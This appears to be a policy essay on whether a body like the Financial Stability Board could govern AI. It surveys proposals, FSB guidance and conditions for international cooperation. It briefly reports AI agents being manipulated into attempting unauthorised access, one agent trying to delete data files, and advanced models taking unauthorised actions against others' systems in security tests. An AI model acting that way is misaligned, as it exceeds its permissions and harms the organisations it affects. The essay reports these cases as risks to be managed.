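Governments could create a new board for AI instead of extending the institute network or the OECD. The idea is older than the AI summits. In *Digital Platforms Require a Global Governance Framework* (2019), Robert Fay, a former Bank of Canada official, proposed a Digital Stability Board for online platforms, modelled on the Financial Stability Board. Since 2023, several writers have applied parts of the model to AI.

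### What the proposals borrow from finance

The best-known proposal is for a Geotechnology Stability Board. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who runs the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed it in *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), an essay in Foreign Affairs. National regulators and international standard-setting bodies would support the board, which would try to prevent AI crises or stop them from spreading. Bremmer and Suleyman also wanted a scientific body like the UN's climate panel, and talks between the United States and China like those on arms control.

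Bremmer and Suleyman took the idea of systemic importance from finance. They argued that certain technology companies matter as much to international stability as the largest banks do to finance, so a global body should deal with them directly. But their essay has no equivalent of the Basel Committee's scores or the capital surcharge.

If someone put an extremely dangerous AI model online, the new board could take it down or direct national authorities to do so. In this respect it would be much stronger than its model, the Financial Stability Board, which cannot order its members to do anything. Governments would probably hesitate to give a new body more power over AI than they gave the Financial Stability Board over banks. Bremmer and Suleyman left open how countries would share out the seats and which leaders the new board would answer to.

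Bremmer later sat on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, whose interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), suggested a "techno-prudential" model. The name comes from macroprudential policy, which protects the financial system as a whole. During a lending boom, for example, regulators may make all banks hold extra capital even if each looks healthy. The AI equivalent might be to watch for dangers that testing one model at a time would miss, such as thousands of companies depending on the same model.

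This was a way of thinking about risk more than a plan for an organisation, so it did not cover membership. In its final report in September 2024, the advisory body recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. It did not recommend a new international agency at that point, but its members thought governments might need one with powers of verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious.

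Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) came out of a workshop the company held with outside experts. Christina Parajon Skinner wrote its chapter on the Board, the Basel Committee, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Action Task Force. Other chapters cover aviation, nuclear energy, particle physics and climate science. In the opening pages, Microsoft argues that asking which functions AI needs is more useful than asking which institution it should copy. Two of those functions, managing new risks to global stability and getting countries to apply common standards consistently, come partly from the Board. Microsoft expects many organisations to share the work, which avoids the question of who would sit on a single board.

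Microsoft would also start with industry standards and build both domestic regulation and international governance on them. In banking, public officials on the Basel Committee write the international standard first, and banks then comment on the draft. An AI developer has an obvious interest in writing the first version itself. Microsoft argues that private companies are pioneering the technology. That is true, but banks also knew more than their supervisors about the products that failed in 2008.

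*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described four possible institutions, one each for scientific consensus, rule-making, access to AI and safety research. The rule-making institution, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. Its members could be governments alone or governments together with companies and other groups. Several of the paper's contributors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

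Among financial bodies, Ho and colleagues compare this organisation with the Financial Action Task Force, not the Board. The Task Force publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering, and banks elsewhere then treat business with those countries more cautiously. A country that ignores its standards therefore faces economic consequences, whereas the Board relies mainly on peer review and embarrassment.

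Trager, Harack and colleagues developed a similar idea in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies. Governments could then ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and stop selling those countries specialised chips. These restrictions would give governments a strong reason to join, although customs officials might find it hard to tell which goods were made with such AI.

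Ho and colleagues expected a rule-making body to struggle mainly with persuading countries to take part and keeping standards up to date. The second problem is worse for AI than for banking. The bank surcharge took more than nine years from request to full effect, and an AI standard that took as long might describe systems that nobody used any more. The paper also leaves open whether a new organisation or an existing one should do the job.

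In 2025 and 2026, Velasco and colleagues made smaller proposals for the AI summits, none of which includes a board that would write standards.

### Who holds which part of the work

Meanwhile, governments and companies have taken up parts of the work outside the summit series.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel writes an annual report that summarises existing research without prescribing policy, and presents it to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its co-chairs also update the General Assembly up to twice a year.

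The same resolution created the Global Dialogue, an annual meeting where governments and others discuss international cooperation and exchange experience. The General Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The co-chairs summarise the discussions, but the Dialogue has no mandate to write binding rules or check whether countries follow them.

On 23 November 2026, António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A Secretary-General can only ask governments to accept this task and its deadline.

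Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

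Companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The accord has firmer dates than the Paris Call, but it is between companies and one government.

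### Twelve practices for financial firms

The Financial Stability Board has also worked on AI, assessing its possible effects on financial stability in 2017 and 2024. For 2026 the United States, as G20 president, asked the Board for something more practical. The Board published draft guidance for financial firms on 10 June, took comments until 22 July and issued the final version on 15 October.

The Financial Stability Board's (FSB's) draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) covers all types of financial firm. Banks, for example, already use AI to detect fraud and assess credit risk, but are more cautious about letting it make core financial decisions. The draft's twelve practices fall into three groups.

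| Group | Practices | What a firm might do |
|---|---|---|
| Running the organisation | Strategy and oversight, accountability, risk management, adaptability | Have senior managers decide how much AI risk to accept |
| Managing each use of AI | Risk assessment, choice of model, data, explainability, performance, human oversight | Test an AI system before using it and keep monitoring it afterwards |
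| Security and suppliers | Cyber risk, outside providers | Plan for the loss of an AI supplier |

A large bank that lets AI agents carry out critical work should take more precautions than a small insurer that uses AI to summarise documents. Agents need particular care: in one case study, a large life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems without permission, and one agent tried to delete data files, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). After the consultation, the Board added more on agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers.

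As usual, the work began with a G20 request and ended with a report for ministers. Michelle Bowman of the US Federal Reserve chaired the responsible committee, and Ho Hern Shin of Singapore's financial regulator led the group on AI. They finished within the US's year-long G20 presidency, much faster than the G20's bodies wrote the bank surcharge.

But the Board asked much less of its members this time. The FSB (2026) said in June that the practices were not meant to become an international standard. The Board can encourage a bank's directors to consult the practices, but a member country breaks no commitment if its banks do not.

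The Board also said that the practices were not designed to address the risks that had recently emerged from frontier AI, although some would help firms respond to them. Guidance on using AI well does little to protect a firm from an attacker who uses AI against it.

### Why the Board's chair wrote about frontier models

Andrew Bailey took up that problem in his letter of 28 August 2026 to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. His previous two letters focused on other subjects, including the Middle East conflict and private credit, according to Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system*.

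A frontier model that is good at finding faults in software can help attackers break into many systems quickly and cheaply. Banks then have to repair their software faster, and hurried repairs can cause new failures. Many banks also rely on the same few technology companies, so one successful attack could interrupt payments or trading at several banks at once. Customers and investors who cannot tell which bank will be hit next may also pull their money out of sound ones.

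Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but withheld it from the public because of its hacking abilities. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, reported that during security tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute, advanced models had taken unauthorised actions against other organisations' systems.

According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026), Bailey wanted financial firms to find and fix weaknesses faster and to be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", meaning empty machines. He also wanted them to prepare for attacks that disrupt many firms at once or a supplier they share.

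These are ordinary requests from a financial regulator, but Bailey's letter also called for governments to support "safe and responsible model release and deployment on a global basis" (quoted in Vasques, 2026, *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*). Banks can improve their own defences but have no control over when an AI company releases a model that attackers could use. Bailey added that differences between countries' laws and defences could create weaknesses, because an attack that starts in one country can do damage in others. G20 leaders used much the same reasoning about banks in 2008.

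Bailey wrote that safe release should "in my view" be a priority. The Board adopts policy by consensus, so the chair's opinion does not commit it. He did not propose a test for models, a limit on their abilities or a body to set them. When it announced the letter, the Financial Stability Board promised only to look at what it could do "within its mandate and expertise".

### Where the Board's remit stops

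The financial authorities in the Board's Plenary can question a bank's reliance on one AI supplier or make the bank test its backup systems, but they generally have no power to make an AI developer delay a release.

Financial authorities have some indirect influence. If many large banks insisted on better security information before buying a model, developers would have a commercial reason to provide it. The EU and Britain also have laws that let authorities oversee technology companies that the financial system depends on. But those laws concern services to financial firms, so they would not help much with a dangerous model that its developer released to everyone else.

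Finance ministers are also poorly placed to act on a request about model release, because other ministries usually handle AI policy. In most countries, a finance minister who agreed with Bailey would have to persuade colleagues to act.

The October letter dealt mainly with work the Board could do itself. Basar (2026), in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*, reports that the letter introduced the final practices and promised more work in 2027 on the safe adoption of AI across the financial system. Basar's summary mentions AI risks but does not repeat the August call for safe model release.

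The Financial Stability Board's Plenary met in Basel on 16 and 17 November and agreed that advanced AI models had increased the risks to the financial system. It discussed more work on keeping services running during disruptions, on AI and fraud, and on updating the Board's earlier reports, according to the Japanese news article *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

The members also worried about how companies were paying for AI. A year earlier they had warned that the prices of AI-related securities might fall suddenly. By November 2026 they were more concerned that debt was growing rapidly to fund AI investment, and that borrowers might be unable to repay it if revenues disappointed. This risk is clearly within the Board's remit, and it would be a financial problem even if every AI model were safe.

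AI is one of the Board's priorities for 2027, when Britain holds the G20 presidency. The Board will publish its final work plan early that year.

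## Whether the conditions of 2009 existed for AI

G20 leaders assigned the work on financial rules during a crisis, and most of it went to people who already regulated banks. The governments at Bletchley and Seoul had no crisis and no comparable group of existing regulators, so a better-written mandate might have made little difference. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) take roughly this view in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, published in March by Chatham House, a think tank in London.

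Wilkinson and colleagues credit the 2008 response to four conditions: all the major economies suffered, experts understood the causes, suitable institutions already existed, and a few authorities could act quickly. Three more conditions mattered for the handover to the Board. Regulators had legal power at home, they agreed on the capital ratio as a measure, and both the United States and China took part.

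| Condition | Finance in 2009 | AI in 2023–24 | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared harm | A worldwide slump | Mostly forecasts | Some real harm, nothing on the scale of 2008 |
| Understood causes | Broad agreement, most of it recent | Ministers wanted more data | Common scientific reports, with large gaps |
| Existing institutions | The Forum and the rule-writing committees | Institutes a few months old | A working network and a UN panel |
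| Concentrated authority | Finance ministries and central banks | Many ministries, and the developers | Much the same |
| Legal power at home | Bank supervisors had it | Few governments had any over frontier models | The EU has some, US access is voluntary |
| Agreed measure | The capital ratio, with known faults | None | Shared advice on testing, but no common scale |
| The US and China | Both in the G20 | Both at Bletchley, China outside the later safety texts | Direct talks, but no shared technical body |

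### Shared harm

The harm in 2008 was more uneven than Wilkinson and colleagues suggest when they write that all the major economies faced bank failures and frozen credit at the same time. In their Washington declaration, the G20 leaders noted that many emerging economies were "still experiencing good growth", although the slowdown was beginning to reach them. The leaders also blamed regulators in "some advanced countries". China, India and Brazil were therefore helping to repair a system that others had broken. They had reason to help, because a long slump would hurt them too and the declaration promised emerging economies more say in the Forum and the IMF.

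In 2023 and 2024, severe harm from frontier AI was mostly a forecast. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) described what models could do, such as help someone make a biological weapon. By 2026 some harm was real. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July meeting of experts who counted cyberattacks and deepfake harassment among the harms already happening. In August the chair of the FSB warned G20 finance ministers about frontier AI. Still, nothing that has gone wrong with AI compares with the financial crisis of autumn 2008.

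A forecast might unite governments before AI does any damage, if they all believed it. But a forecast is easier to dismiss than a failed bank, especially for a government that expects to gain from AI. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), analysts described AI as a risk that the United States and China share, but warned of competition between them.

### Understood causes

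The G20 leaders set out the causes of the financial crisis in two paragraphs, and the Forum had already recommended specific steps to address many of them. Much of this understanding was new, though. Only seven months earlier, the Forum had been broadly satisfied with cross-border cooperation.

The ministers at Seoul admitted that they needed "more empirical data" on certain AI risks. Since then, Bengio's reports and the UN scientific panel have given governments a common account of the evidence. According to Tanner and colleagues, both still find gaps in how people measure and reduce risks before an AI system is released.

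The UN panel also pointed out that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. If so, a government that insists on understanding the causes first may not act until a disaster has happened. Governments can agree on a rule earlier, but they may get it wrong. The first Basel accord spread around the world even though its minimum capital requirement turned out to be too low.

### Institutions and authority

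The Financial Stability Forum was also weak, and leaders strengthened it in less than five months, so the weakness of the AI institutes in 2024 need not have ruled out a handover. But leaders could enlarge the Forum quickly because its members already had powers over banks, while most AI institutes had no such powers over developers.

The AI institutes were also very new when ministers met in Seoul. The British and American ones were about six months old, and the network did not yet exist. By late 2026 there were more bodies to choose from, but some had an uncertain future. The UN panel has a three-year term, while the General Assembly has authorised only one more meeting of the UN's Global Dialogue. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to create a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and plans to host in Shanghai. A leader who wanted to hand over work on AI safety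 would now have to choose between organisations with rival backers.

Concentrated authority explains the rescue of the banks better than it explains the new rules. Wilkinson and colleagues are referring to the emergency loans, guarantees and bailouts of 2008, when central banks and finance ministries could bypass the usual obstacles. Committees that work by consensus produced the rules much more slowly. The handover was easier because each country had a few institutions responsible for banks, so everyone knew who should receive the leaders' requests.

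A request about frontier AI might go to a science ministry, a security agency or a trade department. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets the US government see new models before release if the developers agree. He put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge. NIST, which houses the American institute, has only a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues found it unclear whether the early access would inform the institute's own tests.

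Authority over AI is concentrated in the sense that only a few companies build frontier models. The sixteen companies that made voluntary promises at the Seoul summit included many of the leading developers. But a company can drop such a promise when a competitor gets ahead, and most governments have no supervisor who could stop it.

### Legal power at home

At Seoul, ministers recognised their "increasing role in promoting" outside tests of dangerous models. Bank supervisors, by contrast, have the legal power to carry out inspections themselves. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that governments lack the computing power, expertise and legal authority to examine companies' models independently or compel disclosure.

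The position in late 2026 is mixed. The EU has an AI law and an office to apply it, but has postponed the law's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. Trump's June order allows the government up to 30 days with a model before release, but expressly rules out compulsory licensing.

Domestic law can follow an international agreement, as it did in finance. G20 leaders asked for measures on the largest banks in September 2009, and Congress passed the law authorizing the American surcharge in July 2010. AI ministers could have agreed on thresholds first and asked their parliaments for powers later. However, Congress was adding to the duties of a central bank that already supervised large banking groups, while an AI law would often have to create the supervisor as well.

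### An agreed measure

Bank supervisors had a number to debate, the capital ratio. It had known faults, but they could correct them, for example by tightening the definition of capital or raising the minimum.

The Seoul ministers listed factors that governments might consider when judging a model, including its capabilities, limitations and tendencies, its safeguards, how people might use or misuse it, and how widely it would spread. They had no way of combining these factors into a score. Later that year, the institutes' pilot exercise showed that even one model's score on one test could depend on who ran the test.

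The institutes now have joint guidance on testing, but in July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, launched a separate international initiative to pool evaluation methods and benchmarks. Countries could end up with two sets of measurements.

Any measure will also become outdated quickly. The UN panel reported that the software tasks AI agents can handle were doubling in size roughly every four to seven months. At that pace, the tasks would have grown to between 7 and 32 times their original size during the twenty months the institute network took to finish its first guide.

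A measure can also come after the handover, as it did when the Basel Committee designed its score for the largest banks after leaders had asked for tougher standards. But the Committee could use figures that banks already recorded, whereas AI evaluators first have to produce the data, and they still disagree about what some of it means.

### The United States and China

The United States and China were both in the G20, and China joined the Financial Stability Forum in March 2009. In AI, China signed the Bletchley Declaration but did not sign the Seoul ministers' statement or join the network of AI safety institutes. As recently as March 2026, Wilkinson and colleagues thought competition between the two countries had stalled talks on global AI governance. They argued that the United States had no incentive to constrain its own industry by treaty, and that China could not let outsiders inspect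 confidential models.

China and the US have since moved faster than that account suggests. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported that in September they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that, according to the White House, they agreed to call the technology "super intelligence".

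On 19 November, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. The two presidents also agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but Udinmwen reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how this would work.

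These agreements make the condition much less of an obstacle than it was in 2024. But they do not yet assign a task to any technical body, and an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong.

China's absence may have mattered less than it seems. Many countries adopted the Basel Committee's capital rules without having a seat on it, so a group of Western governments could have started on AI in the same way. The UN panel's figures lend this some support, since the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. But China is still clearly second, and its developers' models are used far beyond its borders. American companies would have an obvious complaint about limits that did not apply to their main foreign competitors.

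*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, contrasts the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, with the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The treaty became possible once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. By this reasoning, the United States and China will accept common limits on AI when both feel vulnerable and neither thinks the limits would lock in the other's lead.

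### What a single precedent can show

One successful case is a poor basis for deciding which of seven conditions were necessary. Wilkinson and colleagues compared the financial crisis with two other crises, but three cases cannot separate the effects of four conditions either. Some of the conditions may have been present in 2009 without having much effect.

Hatz found similar warnings in the nuclear literature. Scholars there caution that history cannot directly show what would have happened otherwise and that a single case proves little. Many also doubt that governments could copy the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI. Inspectors can look for uranium much more easily than for software, private companies do most of the work on AI, and governments disagree more about the danger than they did after Hiroshima. Most of these objections apply to copying the Financial Stability Board too,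 although banks are also private and their business is hardly more tangible than software.

But Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful even when two fields are very different, because it can supply precise concepts, show what would fail, and make people take ambitious proposals seriously. Used this way, the handover is a good source of questions about who has a task, who can apply the result and who checks. The similarities between banks and AI companies are too limited to show whether another Board would work for AI.

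### A Seoul task rewritten

The ministers' plan to develop proposals on risk thresholds before the Paris summit can serve as a test case. The version below, which no government proposed, illustrates how the plan might have read in the style of the Washington Action Plan.

> *Immediate action by January 31, 2025:* The British and American AI safety institutes, and any others that wish to join, should propose a threshold at which a model's help with chemical or biological weapons would pose a severe risk, and a test for measuring that help. Leaders will review the proposal at the Paris summit.

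This gives the task to two named bodies, sets a date and specifies where they should report. It covers only one of the dangers the ministers mentioned, because eight months would have been short even for that one.

The two institutes could probably have written a first proposal. They had technical staff, and the day before, leaders had backed cooperation between institutes in a statement published by the UK Government. Sixteen companies were due to publish their own thresholds by the Paris summit, so the institutes could have compared their drafts and shown where they differed. The proposal might have offered a range and listed the disagreements.

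Getting governments to accept a limit would have been harder. China had signed neither Seoul text and would have had little reason to accept a limit that British and American officials had written. Velasco and colleagues warned in 2025 that if the summits relied heavily on the institute network, China and other countries outside it might feel excluded. Some of the ministers' countries, such as Nigeria and Chile, were also outside the network.

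Developers would probably have supplied comments but resisted a common threshold that could stop a release, because they had just won the right to set their own. The United States might also have refused. It changed presidents three weeks before the Paris summit and did not sign even the summit's much milder statement.

If ministers had asked someone to draft a threshold for the Paris summit, the result would probably have been a technical paper that nobody had to follow. That would still have been more than Paris got, because governments would have had a draft to criticise and would have known who objected to it. The missing conditions made a binding threshold very unlikely in 2025, but they do not explain why ministers never asked for a first draft.

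### Does such a body need a crisis first?

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rapid progress may become possible only when the harm from inaction is too great to ignore. They think better-designed summits cannot overcome the conflicting interests of the main governments and companies. They do not want a crisis, but they expect one to create a brief opportunity for rules that governments now resist.

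Their own cases show how uncertain that opportunity is. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Britain reorganised its response to cyber emergencies afterwards, but the attack led to very little new international governance because no institution had the authority or a plan. COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by the official count and still produced hardly any lasting international arrangements. Governments argued about where the disease came from and competed for vaccines, and they had given the World Health Organization no powers of enforcement.

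Velasco and colleagues see more room for gradual growth. They think the main difficulty is keeping governments committed. Participants could begin with a small team, learn whether they trust it and give it more to do later. The plan's weakness is that somebody still has to take the first step, and in July 2026 Velasco and colleagues were still asking for a more durable secretariat.

The history of financial rules fits both accounts. The Basel Committee, the Forum and the Board each followed a crisis, but governments kept building on the institutions created after earlier crises. By 2008 they could draw on more than thirty years of committee work, which ministers discussing AI in 2023 lacked.

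Governments can sometimes agree without a crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the 2016 Kigali Amendment, in which governments agreed to phase down a group of gases used in cooling. American officials had led the drafting of a text years earlier, which governments could use once their interests aligned. The paper therefore recommends drafting AI agreements now. Chatham House also suggests that the institute network could host teams of experts who respond to AI emergencies across borders.

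In practice, both groups want governments to strengthen technical bodies before anything goes wrong, but they disagree about how much those bodies could achieve in the meantime. The American and Chinese agreements of 2026 are some evidence for the more hopeful view, because the two governments reached them without an AI disaster on the scale of the 2008 financial crisis. But an emergency channel between rivals is also one of the preparations Wilkinson and colleagues recommend, and neither government has yet accepted a limit on what its companies may build.
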